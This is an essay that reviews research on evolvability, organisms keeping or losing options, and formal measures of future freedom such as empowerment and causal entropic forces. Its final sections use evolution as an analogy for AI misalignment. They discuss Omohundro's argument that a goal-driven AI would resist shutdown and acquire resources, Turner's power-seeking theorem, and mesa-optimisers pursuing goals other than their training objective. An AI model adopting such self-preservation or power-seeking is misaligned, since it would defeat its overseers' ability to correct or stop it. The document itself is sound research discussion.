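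*Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* points out that the experiment compared fitness twice, at the start and the end, each time over about a day. A direct test of long-term success would be to mark the two lineages, let them evolve together many times, and count how often each prevailed. Luck is still a poor explanation, because the same reversal appeared on average across independent populations in the replays. But the winners' potential could help them only because they survived long enough to use it. If they had begun twice as far behind, they would have had roughly half as much time to catch up.

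### A gene that switches back and forth

Lenski's bacteria adapted to one steady environment. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, set up an experiment in which bacteria repeatedly needed the same two changes. In an unshaken tube, the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* tends to evolve back and forth between two forms. One makes cellulose and builds a mat at the surface, where oxygen is plentiful. Mutants that make no cellulose then thrive in the mat. When those mutants start a new tube, they soon use up the oxygen in the liquid, which gives mat-builders the advantage again.

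The researchers started each tube with one form, waited three or six days, and then looked for colonies of the other. They started the next tube with a single colony of the new form, so each change of form required a new mutation. If the required form did not appear, they declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. They ran four groups of eight lineages each.

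One group died out at the 48th change. In two others, bacteria with faulty DNA repair took over and mutated at about 300 and 350 times the normal rate across the whole genome. In the fourth group, which the researchers followed for 80 changes, the overall mutation rate stayed the same, but one gene became extremely prone to mutation.

A copying error had duplicated a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of this gene. When such a sequence occurs several times in a row, the copying process can slip and add or drop a repeat. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble the rest of the gene and disable it, which turns the cell into a mat-builder. Dropping the extra repeat restores the gene, and so does adding two more, because 21 extra letters make seven complete groups of three. With five extra repeats, the gene mutated in this way about 10,000 times as often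 as in the ancestor. As changes of this kind became common, the share of lineages that died out at each change fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

In a follow-up, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a clone with one extra repeat, used populations one thirtieth as large as before, and allowed only 24 hours for each change. Most lineages made the first change by losing the extra repeat, and all of these failed to make the second. The lineages that lasted had made the first change by gaining repeats. After ten changes, the surviving lineages had eight extra repeats on average, and some had 16. Losing and gaining repeats both produced the form the bacteria needed at first, but only gaining them let the bacteria change back quickly enough.

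This experiment is the strongest evidence that selection among lineages can build a capacity for future change. The researchers calculated that all four groups would have died out early if surviving lineages had not replaced extinct ones. But they enforced every extinction and replacement themselves, under a regime they call "contrived", and they think such strict conditions are probably uncommon in nature. They suggest disease-causing bacteria as an exception, because these have to keep changing to escape their hosts' immune systems, and many have similar repeats in the genes involved.

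The gene also gave the bacteria easy access to only two forms, both of which their ancestors had needed many times, which is much narrower than a general ability to cope with unforeseen conditions. The gene did have one wider benefit. When a lineage stopped building mats through a change in the repeats, it also had other mutations in 19 of 91 cases, compared with 10 of 167 when it stopped in another way. Some of these extra mutations raised fitness, probably because bacteria that switched early had more time to adapt in other respects.

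### Abilities that disappear when unused

Lineages also lose options, sometimes permanently. Lenski's bacteria have lived on glucose for decades, with little use for their ability to grow on other foods. Early work suggested that this ability had declined rapidly and in similar ways across the populations. That pattern would make sense if the mutations that improved growth on glucose also impaired growth on other foods.

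Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found a problem with the respiration measurements used in the earlier studies, which showed the bacteria getting worse at using glucose even though they grew faster on it. Leiby and Marx instead measured growth directly, mostly on foods for which the earlier work had reported losses. After 20,000 generations, they found 165 cases of faster growth than in the ancestor and 99 of slower growth, but after 50,000 generations they found 119 faster and 167 slower.

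Most of the later losses occurred in populations that had evolved high mutation rates. These populations had 39 gains and 115 losses, while the others had 80 gains and 52 losses. The main cause therefore seems to be that random mutations damaged unused abilities and selection did not remove those mutations. A cooling test also supports this explanation. Many mutations make proteins less stable, and a lower temperature can partly compensate. When the researchers cooled the cultures from 37 to 30 °C, fast-mutating bacteria regained the ability to grow in 35 of the 61 cases in which they had lost it altogether, compared with 6 of 23 for the rest.

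A high mutation rate can thus either keep a lineage's options open or close them. It helped two of Barnett's groups keep finding the form they needed, but over tens of thousands of generations it can destroy abilities the lineage is not using.

Bacteria that live permanently inside insects have lost far more. *Buchnera*, which lives in the cells of aphids, has a genome of about 640,000 DNA letters, compared with about 4.6 million in its relative *E. coli*. It still makes amino acids that aphids cannot get from plant sap, but it can no longer live on its own. Its host supplies much of what it once had to make or find, so many genes stopped being useful. Few of the bacteria pass from a mother aphid to her young, so harmful losses spread more easily by chance. A bacterium shut inside a cell also has little opportunity to pick up replacement genes from others. *Buchnera* has persisted for well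 over 100 million years with very few options because aphids have kept providing the conditions it needs.

Cave animals have lost their eyes in hundreds of separate lineages and probably thousands, according to *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023). The best-studied is the Mexican cavefish, which can still breed with its sighted relatives from surface rivers. One explanation is that mutations that damage the eyes accumulate because they do no harm in the dark. Another is that selection favours fish without eyes, either because eyes use energy or because the genes that reduce eyes also improve other senses.

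Measurements of the fish's tissues show that an adult saves substantial energy by not maintaining eyes. The saving during growth is probably small, since cavefish embryos begin to form eyes that later degenerate. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* adds that fish from outside still enter many blind populations, which should keep reintroducing the genes for sight. Accumulated damage alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. Rétaux and Casane (2013), in *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, conclude that chance and selection both contributed, and Culver and colleagues also think this most likely. Under either explanation, the possibility of the fish's descendants returning to the light did nothing to preserve their eyes.

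### Lynch's objection

Even when a lineage has a great capacity to evolve, selection may not have favoured that capacity. Lynch (2007), in *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity*, argues that biologists are too quick to treat every feature of living things as an adaptation. He thinks evolvability may be just a by-product of lower-level processes, such as mutation and the random changes in gene frequency that are strongest in small populations.

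Gene duplication shows how this could happen. Suppose a spare copy of a gene lowers fitness by one part in a million. Selection will tend to remove it from a population of hundreds of millions of bacteria. But in a population of 10,000 animals, chance matters far more than such a small disadvantage, and the spare copy may spread to every animal. Much later, a mutation may give it a useful new function. The animals' ancestors had become more evolvable, but only because their population was too small for selection to remove the spare copy.

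*Evolvability Is Inevitable* describes computer models in which evolvability seems to increase without selection for it. In one kind of model, lineages drift at random, and the more evolvable ones spread across a wider variety of forms. Anyone who surveyed the forms would find many evolvable organisms, even if evolvability in general had not increased. In another kind, evolvable lineages are more likely to reach new ways of living, and they leave descendants there. This resembles Gould's argument about complexity, and it means that the existence of many evolvable organisms is only weak evidence that selection favours evolvability.

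A review, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, says that Barnett's experiment proves evolvability is not just a by-product, but the experiment proves this only for one group of lineages in a regime designed to reward evolvability. Even there, the capacity started as a by-product. Before the repeats began to multiply, a series of mutations had alternately disabled and reactivated the gene. Some reactivated it by making the cell use it more, which gave the bacteria the form they needed that week. Heavier use of a gene also makes copying errors in it more likely, so these mutations made the repeats more likely to multiply. Competition between lineages favoured those with more repeats only after that. Likewise, nothing suggests that the eventual winners in Woods's experiment acquired their early mutations because of the options these left open.

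Lynch's objection is therefore strongest against claims about origins, and about traits whose history nobody has observed. To show that selection favoured a capacity because it kept options open, researchers need evidence that lineages with the capacity displaced lineages without it, and that the capacity was the reason. Barnett and colleagues could provide this evidence because they had a record of every extinction.

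### When an option pays for itself

Selection can favour an option if it returns more than it costs within the time over which lineages compete. Suppose an ability costs its bearers 1 per cent of their offspring in every generation and is useful only in a famine, when they leave twice as many survivors as others. If *n* generations pass between famines, each cycle multiplies the bearers' numbers relative to the others by

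2 × 0.99ⁿ

This is greater than 1 only if *n* is less than 69. The ability therefore spreads if famines are more frequent than that and declines if they are rarer, even though it helps during a famine.

A bigger benefit does not remove the limit. Suppose a famine kills every organism without the ability, and half the population has the ability at the start. If famines come once in 100 generations, more than a quarter of the population will still have it when the next one arrives. If famines come once in 1,000 generations, organisms without the ability will outnumber those with it by about 23,000 to 1. In a population of 10,000, probably no organism will have it by then, and the famine will kill everyone.

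An ability that doesn't reduce fitness can disappear too, only more slowly. If mutation destroys it in one of every 10,000 offspring and nothing selects against the loss, half the population will lack it after about 6,900 generations. It will last much longer if its bearers also need the same genes for something they do every day.

Competition between separate populations can extend the period over which an option is useful, because survivors from one place can resettle another. On Aldabra, rails that could still fly replaced the flightless ones after a flood. But the newcomers' descendants lost the ability to fly, because on the island it was a burden in every generation and the next flood was thousands of generations away.

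## 2005 to 2025: future freedom written as an equation

A desert plant holds some seeds back because lineages that did so outgrew their rivals, and it doesn't have to think about its options. But an animal choosing between burrows with one exit and three could respond directly to the number of exits. If selection has given animals a general liking for places that leave more options open, researchers should be able to say what quantity the animals respond to. Since 2005, they have proposed several equations for future freedom. Three of them, for empowerment, causal path entropy and maximum occupancy, start from entropy.

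### Entropy, information and capacity

In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If each outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because someone who always guesses heads will usually be right.

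Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *A* is an action and *S* is what happens afterwards, it is

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)

where *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose a switch controls a lamp, but faulty wiring makes the lamp do the opposite one time in ten. If someone chooses "on" and "off" equally often, the lamp is lit half the time, so *H*(*S*) is 1 bit. Knowing the position of the switch leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A lamp that flickered at random would have the same entropy of 1 bit, but the switch would tell us nothing about it, and the mutual information would be zero.

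The amount of information also depends on how people use the switch. Someone who always leaves it on sends no information through it. Channel capacity is the most information that any pattern of use could send. For the faulty lamp, it is 0.53 bits.

### Empowerment

In 2005 three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire applied channel capacity to an agent's control over its own future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated the agent as the sender and the receiver of a message. It sends the message by acting on the world, and receives it later through its own senses. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

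empowerment = max *I*(*A*₁…*A*ₙ; *S*)

Here *A*₁…*A*ₙ is a sequence of *n* actions, *S* is what the agent senses after the last one, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. An agent has no empowerment if it has a hundred possible actions but they all lead to the same sensation.

If every action has one definite result, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the result, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent on a large square grid can sense its position and, at each step, can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is. These five actions give 25 two-step sequences, but many end in the same cell. In the open, the agent can reach 13 different cells, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only six, which gives 2.58 bits. An agent acting to raise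 its empowerment would therefore leave the corner.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid and looked five steps ahead. Without the box, the agent could reach 61 cells from anywhere, an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocked some routes and lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now reach about 220 different combinations of its own position and the box's. Pushing the box added nothing if the agent could not sense it, because empowerment includes only the control that an agent can perceive.

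The calculation is the same whether or not the box moves, so nobody has to tell the agent that movable boxes are useful. In a 10 × 10 maze, the cells with the highest ten-step empowerment also tended to have the shortest average distance to all other cells, although the agent looked only ten steps ahead and did not need a map of the whole maze.

Klyubin and colleagues gave an evolutionary reason for animals to care about empowerment. Selection provides sparse feedback, because an animal's choices may affect whether it leaves offspring only much later. The researchers hypothesised that evolution would go faster if individuals had an immediate measure, based only on what they can sense and do, that usually pointed towards better chances of survival. This would make the fitness landscape smoother, because small improvements in behaviour would bring some benefit instead of none. Evolution has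 produced other local guides, such as those that keep body temperature and blood sugar within limits, but they differ between groups of animals. Empowerment would apply to any body, including one that had just evolved a new limb.

This is a plausible argument for why a general measure would be useful, but nothing reproduced or evolved in the grid worlds. They show which places score highest on the measure, so the claim that the measure speeds up evolution remained a hypothesis.

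### Weak and strong hypotheses

In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. They suggest that people value being prepared without calculating how each possession will affect their survival. For example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

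This is the weak version. A goat resting in the middle of an open slope would fit it even if the goat merely disliked being near cliffs. In the strong version, the animal's brain computes empowerment. Salge and colleagues mention this version for completeness but do not propose it for living things, since someone would first have to explain how a brain could do the calculation.

They also describe an evolutionary hypothesis, that adaptation tends to increase organisms' empowerment. Sensing and acting both use energy, so selection should remove senses that give an animal no information about what it can affect, and favour senses and limbs that work well together. Blind cavefish fit this reasoning, because eyes give a fish no extra control in complete darkness. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that can live only inside aphids, is a poor fit, because it has lost abilities that its free-living ancestors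 used. The hypothesis is about averages, so one bacterium does not refute it, but a fair test would have to include the many parasites and other dependent species that have lost abilities, as well as the animals that have gained them.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer started from physics instead. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can be tangled in many more ways than they can be straight, so random jostling tends to tangle them. Physicists call this an entropic force and write it as

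*F* = *T*∇*S*

where *T* is temperature, *S* is entropy and ∇*S* is the direction and steepness of the entropy's increase. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, replaced the entropy of a system's present arrangements with the entropy of the paths it could take over a period *τ*:

*S*c = −*k* Σ Pr(path) ln Pr(path)

The sum covers every path that starts from the present state, and *k* is a physical constant. For continuous motion, the sum becomes an integral. This quantity is called causal path entropy. The force pushes the system towards states with more diverse futures, and a "causal path temperature", which replaces *T*, sets its strength. No such force acts on ordinary particles, since it depends on what could happen later. The force describes how something would move if it could estimate its possible futures.

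Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated it in four systems:

- A particle in a box moved to the centre, as far as possible from the walls.
- A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and balanced it. From upright, the cart could easily swing the pole to any other angle.
- A large disk knocked a small disk into a narrow tube, which freed a third disk that the large one could not reach. They compared this to an animal using a tool.
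- Two disks in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach of both, which they compared to cooperation.

The behaviour appeared only if the force could overcome the system's own dynamics and *τ* was long enough, for example longer than the pole took to swing through half a circle.

They suggested that, from a Darwinian perspective, agents driven by this force compete "to consume future histories", much as living things compete for material resources. Agents that kept many futures open would adapt well to change, which might help them survive. But nothing in the simulations reproduced, and no disk competed with one that followed a different rule. The Darwinian reading is an analogy and lacks the kind of evidence that Barnett's bacteria provided.

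Wissner-Gross made larger claims in interviews. He told Inside Science that he and his colleagues viewed the work as "a grand unified theory of intelligence", and that their software chose its own objective. But the researchers had chosen the objective, path diversity, as well as how far ahead to look, which disks the force acted on, and disk sizes that made a tool necessary.

### Kappen's proof

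The physicist Hilbert Kappen found a more basic problem. In *Comment* (2013), he showed that the causal entropic force should be zero in systems like the ones they simulated.

Suppose a particle in a corridor of ten cells moves left or right on the toss of a coin, and stays where it is if it hits an end wall. Over five tosses it can follow 32 equally likely paths, so its path entropy is 5 bits. This holds wherever it starts. Even in an end cell, it is equally likely to stay put or step away from the wall. From there it can reach fewer cells, but it has just as many possible paths. Since path entropy is the same everywhere, nothing pushes the particle towards the middle.

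Kappen's proof covers any system that moves in discrete time steps, where each step depends only on the present state plus normally distributed random noise. The entropy of a whole path is then the sum of the average entropies of its steps. For one variable, the entropy of a step is

½ ln(2π*ν*) + ½

where *ν* is the variance of the noise. The formula contains the noise but not the rule that moves the system. If *ν* is the same in every state, every path of a given length has the same total entropy wherever it starts. *S*c is then a constant, ∇*S*c is zero and so is the force. This is true however short the time steps are. Kappen argued that all four simulations had noise of this kind, so the equation could not explain what they showed.

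He considered three possible fixes. One is to treat time as continuous, but that makes path entropy infinite. Using relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system, would avoid this, but Wissner-Gross and Freer had not specified a reference system. Another is to have walls that absorb the particle and end its path, so that a particle near a wall would have fewer futures. But the paper described the particle as bouncing off the walls elastically.

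The third possibility is that the calculation left out some of the system's variables. For example, if an observer sees only some of the disks, the earlier positions of the visible disks may contain information about the hidden ones, and the entropies of the steps no longer add up in the same way. Kappen accepted that this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle in the box or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer had not said that their results required hidden variables.

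So the videos may show a useful method of control, but if Kappen is right, the published equation doesn't describe that method. Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that a generalised form of empowerment includes a modified, controlled version of causal entropic forcing, in which the agent acts only at the first moment.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in The New Yorker. The science writer Philip Ball first defended it and then partly changed his mind. His *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) recounts one of Marcus and Davis's objections, that the physics was "made up" because real particles don't obviously behave this way. Ball replied that physicists often learn by asking what would happen if a system followed a different rule. Davis thought the disagreement came partly from their disciplines,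 since physicists may admire one short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, whereas psychologists and AI researchers judge a theory by how much it can explain or compute.

Ball came to agree with them about a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica. The video showed the moving disks alongside real animals and included the claim that the software could make money trading stocks, and Ball saw too little evidence for such claims. He still thought the paper itself was modest. His defence of "what if" physics is reasonable, but it does not answer Kappen's objection that the force does not follow from the rule the paper states.

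### Occupying as many futures as possible

A third measure includes the variety of an agent's own behaviour. An empowered agent only needs to be able to do many things, and can sit in the middle of a room without doing any of them. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that the goal of behaviour is to do many things and visit many states, and that food and other rewards are only means to keep going. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. The agent chooses its actions to maximise

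*V* = expected sum over time of *γ*ᵗ [*α* *H*(action) + *β* *H*(next state)]

*H*(action) is the entropy of the agent's choice, and *H*(next state) is the uncertainty that remains about its result. The weights *α* and *β* set how much each term matters. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future at each time *t*.

They proved that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a few conditions, such as giving more credit for rarer paths and adding up over the parts of a path. The proof supports the choice of formula for anyone who already accepts the aim, but it is not evidence that animals have that aim.

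A simple case shows how such an agent avoids death. Suppose it has four actions at every step, of which three are safe and one is fatal. Dead agents have no choices, so death has a value of zero. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to *γ* times the value of where it leads. The value of being alive then satisfies

*V* = ln(3*e*^(*γV*) + 1)

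If *γ* is 0.5, the agent takes the fatal action about once every 11 steps. If *γ* is 0.9, the agent looks further ahead and would lose far more future variety by dying, so it takes that action about once every 59,000 steps. The agent has no separate survival instinct, so how strongly it avoids death depends on how far ahead it looks.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested such agents in simulations. In an arena with four rooms and food in each, an agent that maximised occupancy visited every room when its energy was high and went straight to food when it was low. An agent that maximised food spent most of its time near one food source, even though the researchers randomised some of its actions so that both agents survived equally well. In another simulation, a mouse lured a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it. The occupancy-maximising mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about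 equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90 per cent of cases.

### Noise and death

The three measures can agree in a quiet room and disagree when the world becomes unpredictable or the agent may die.

| | Unpredictable outcomes | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Lower it, since actions control less | Reduces it to zero, since all actions have the same result |
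| Causal path entropy | Raise it, since more varied paths become possible | Depends on how the model treats the paths of a dead agent |
| Maximum occupancy | Raise it if *β* is positive; not rewarded if *β* is zero | Has no value, because the model gives the dead one action and one state |

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the effect of noise by making the agent move at random in one of the four rooms, whatever action it chose. Agents with a higher *β* spent more time in that room, while agents that looked further ahead spent less because they could not reliably get food there. An empowerment-maximising agent would have no reason to enter, because its actions would not affect where it moved.

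Kiefer objects to the way the maximum occupancy model treats death. After a real animal dies, its body decays, and its molecules can take many more arrangements than they could while it was alive. An agent that only maximized entropy should therefore favor death. The simulated agents avoid it only because the researchers separate the agent and its set of actions from everything else, and stop counting entropy once the agent has no actions left.

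This is a serious problem for *β* above zero and for causal path entropy, because both reward variety that nobody controls. It is less serious when *β* is zero, because a corpse makes no choices, however many ways its molecules can move. But the agent then maximises the variety of a living animal's behaviour, so the definition already requires the animal to stay alive.

The measures also predict different behaviour. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated agents on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent could tell whether a source had food only by going there. Agents that maximised occupancy kept moving between the two sources. Agents that maximised empowerment mostly stayed near one, where they had more control. Agents that followed active inference, a theory in which an agent tries to reach preferred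 states and reduce its uncertainty, also mostly stayed near one source.

Moreno-Bote helped to devise the occupancy principle, and a tiny grid with chosen settings can't show which theory describes animals, though it does show that "animals maximise their future freedom" can mean several different hypotheses. For a bird with two uncertain feeding sites, one hypothesis predicts that it will commute between them and another that it will stay at one.

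### Why options help with almost any goal

An agent may keep its options open without valuing them for their own sake. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps achieve almost any goal. A robot whose only goal was to play chess would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not play chess afterwards. Bostrom later named this pattern instrumental convergence.

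Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to one permanent outcome, and the right branch leads to a junction with three others. Whatever the four outcomes are, the best one is on the right in three quarters of their possible rankings, so a patient agent that always chooses the best outcome should turn right in those cases.

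The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe which one it is in, and that it acts optimally for its goal. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller set, so that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Swapping the labels then turns every goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. The result about permanent outcomes, as at the fork, also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over the long run. An impatient agent might turn left because the outcome there comes sooner.

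The theorem counts possible goals and does not predict what an agent with a particular goal will do. If an agent likes the left-hand outcome best, it should turn left even if there are a million outcomes on the right. Selection has not given animals goals at random, so the theorem does not show that most animals seek options. The theorem applies more naturally to an animal that doesn't know what it will need. If the animal may face a drought, a predator or a rival tomorrow, several routes out of a valley are useful for the same reason that three outcomes are better than one. This gives a general reason for the corkscrew, and for selection to favour a liking for options where needs are hard to foresee.

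Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that agents may also seek power for its own sake. If two regions offer the same immediate reward, an agent interested only in that reward may be indifferent between them, but one that values empowerment will choose the region where it has more control. This distinction is sound, but their larger claim, that an ideal reward-maximising agent also maximises empowerment, is less convincing. It relies on the gap between two policies shrinking to zero as the agent learns. In their equations, closing this gap makes an estimate of the agent's empowerment exact, but the agent need not have moved to a region where its empowerment is greater.

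### Do animals and people seek options?

In 1980 the psychologists Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden tested whether pigeons value having a choice for its own sake. The birds could work for access to several keys or to a single key, and got the same food either way. They modestly preferred several keys. This preference may have evolved if their ancestors often lost feeding places, since a second one would then have been useful.

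In an experiment by Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely (2004), volunteers played a computer game in which they earned money by clicking in rooms behind three doors. When neglected doors began to shrink and disappear, players spent clicks on keeping them open and earned less than they could have. This supports the idea that people seek options, though doing so doesn't always serve them well.

The largest study of empowerment in human behaviour, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* by Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023), analysed the choices of 29,493 players of the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects, such as mud from earth and water. They tried combinations that were likely to work, but they also preferred to make objects that would probably lead to many further objects. This preference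 disappeared in a version of the game without meaningful names, which suggests that players had been using their knowledge of the real world to judge what each object might lead to.

This is good evidence that empowerment, or something close to it, guides human play. The study used a simpler measure than channel capacity, based on how many new objects each object could help create. But the game is about making new objects, so players who wanted a large collection had an ordinary reason to choose objects that led to more. The study therefore supports the weak hypothesis better than the claim that people value options for their own sake.

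Other animals give up their options permanently. Barnacle larvae swim freely and explore the surfaces they land on, then cement themselves to one for life. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate intensively for a few weeks before they are a year old, then all die after stress hormones cause their immune systems to collapse. A male that maximised any of the three measures would stop mating before it killed him.

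Selection can favour such a death. Suppose one type of animal limits its breeding effort, leaves two young that survive to breed the following year, and has a 30 per cent chance of surviving to breed again itself. On average its lineage multiplies by 2.3 a year. Another type puts all its effort into one season, leaves an average of 2.5 surviving young and dies. Its lineage multiplies by 2.5 a year, so it eventually replaces the first type. Selection favours dying after one season whenever the average number of extra surviving young exceeds the parent's chance of breeding again.

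Many female octopuses also stop eating while they guard their eggs, and die at about the time the eggs hatch. In 1977 the biologist Jerome Wodinsky removed a pair of glands from females that had already laid. The females abandoned their eggs, started feeding again and lived much longer. Their bodies could have survived longer without the operation, but hormones from the glands prevented it. If selection had shaped animals only to keep their options open, it should have removed or weakened this hormonal signal.

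These deaths do not refute the weak hypothesis of Salge and colleagues, which applies only when an organism has no specific goal. A male antechinus in the breeding season clearly has one. But to test the hypothesis, biologists need a way to tell whether an animal has a specific goal before they see what it does. Otherwise they could count every animal that keeps its options open as evidence and explain away every animal that gives them up by saying it had a specific goal.

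## 2019 to 2026: evolution as an analogy for training AI

A male antechinus that breeds itself to death leaves more offspring than it would by holding back. Much human behaviour has no such explanation. Many people who could raise six children have one or none, and spend the time and money on other things. Some AI safety researchers think this should worry anyone who trains AI systems. Their argument runs:

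1. Natural selection favoured traits that raised inclusive fitness.
2. It produced people who mostly pursue other things.
3. Training also favours whatever raises a score.
4. A trained system may therefore pursue something other than its score.

One example is enough to show that this can happen, but not that it usually happens or that the difference will be large and dangerous. For those stronger claims to follow, training would have to resemble evolution in whatever respects caused the mismatch in people. Most of the dispute is about these claims.

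### From a footnote to a book

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced technical terms for the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call something an optimiser if it searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and the network it produces may be one too, for instance if it predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

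There are then two objectives: the one training uses to improve the network, and the one the network uses to choose its actions. Inner misalignment is a difference between them. Outer misalignment is a separate problem, in which the training objective doesn't match what the programmers want.

Suppose an agent learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. Every door in training happens to be red. An agent that pursues red things will get the same reward as one that pursues doors, so the reward does not favour either goal. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent that pursues red things may still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects, which nobody intended.

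Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate the same thing. Plants mostly follow fixed responses that selection built into them, but human brains make plans, and a person may plan a life without children. In a footnote, they warned that the comparison would not "live up to intense scrutiny" and offered it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist.

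In 2022 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the comparison to forecast that AI systems would at some point start working well in areas far from their training, but that their alignment would not extend to those areas. He called this the "sharp left turn". Human abilities had similarly extended from the savannah to the moon. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't yet reason about fitness. When people later could, they invented condoms rather than adopting fitness as their aim.

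Soares and Yudkowsky devoted a chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", to the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used the example of our taste for sweet and fatty foods, which now leads us to eat Oreos and Doritos. Better technology turned a small gap between what people pursued and what helped them into a large one. He expects AI systems' present helpfulness to fail in a similar way. Engineers have little chance of seeing the gap in advance. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they know even less about how a model's billions of parameters produce its behaviour than biologists know about how a person's DNA produces theirs.

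### Whether people pursue fitness

The second premise comes from evolutionary psychology. In "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" (1992), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". They meant that selection has given us many separate mechanisms, such as those for choosing food, judging mates and fearing heights, each of which tended to raise fitness in the conditions where it evolved. No part of the brain calculates their combined effect on fitness. When conditions change, the mechanisms keep working the same way, whether or not they still help.

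Parents with small families can invest more in each child, but this did not lead to more descendants in a 2012 study by Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson. The study used records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants up to 2009. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, as did their own children, but they left fewer descendants.

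Sperm donation is a simpler test. A man who cared only about his genetic contribution would be eager to donate, since other people would raise the children. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered one donor to stop after he had fathered at least 550 children. He is famous because few men behave like this, and sperm banks generally have to pay donors.

People also love children who carry none of their genes. In a study published in 2023, Susan Golombok and colleagues compared 65 British families who had used surrogacy or donated eggs or sperm with 52 who had conceived without help. When the children were 20, parents and children had equally good relationships in both groups. The study shows that parents' love doesn't depend on genetic ties, but people may still care about those ties, since most of the parents had turned to donation because they had no other way to have a child.

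People may still care about reproduction. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay that disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that most people want a future containing people like themselves, and that this is a wish for their genes to spread. Yudkowsky and Soares had accepted that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but doubted that they care about genes. The essay replies that the two are the same thing in terms of natural selection. Selection would not favour a body that packed ten copies of its DNA into every cell, because it would contain far more copies of each gene but leave no more offspring.

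That is right about the biology, but it doesn't show what people want. In another 2022 essay, Soares asked whether parents would feel that almost everything of value had been lost if their children gave up their genomes and continued in silicon. He also asked whether readers would agree to die so that something else could use their atoms to multiply their genes as efficiently as possible. Most people would presumably refuse. One reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* pointed out that people have far more babies than chance would explain but far fewer than they could, and that whether to call this "aligned" is a matter of interpretation. The second premise is sound if it means that people pursue many things connected with fitness, including children, but seldom fitness itself.

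### Eight billion people

The AI writer Jacob Cannell, who elsewhere proposes human empowerment as a goal for AI, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argued that only the outcome matters, and that humans outnumber a typical species of great ape by more than 10,000 to one. He also argued that if intelligence regularly led animals to stop reproducing, archaeologists should find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had done so. He added that some people do aim to have descendants, as noble families concerned with bloodlines did, and that such people would become more common if other motives for having children failed.

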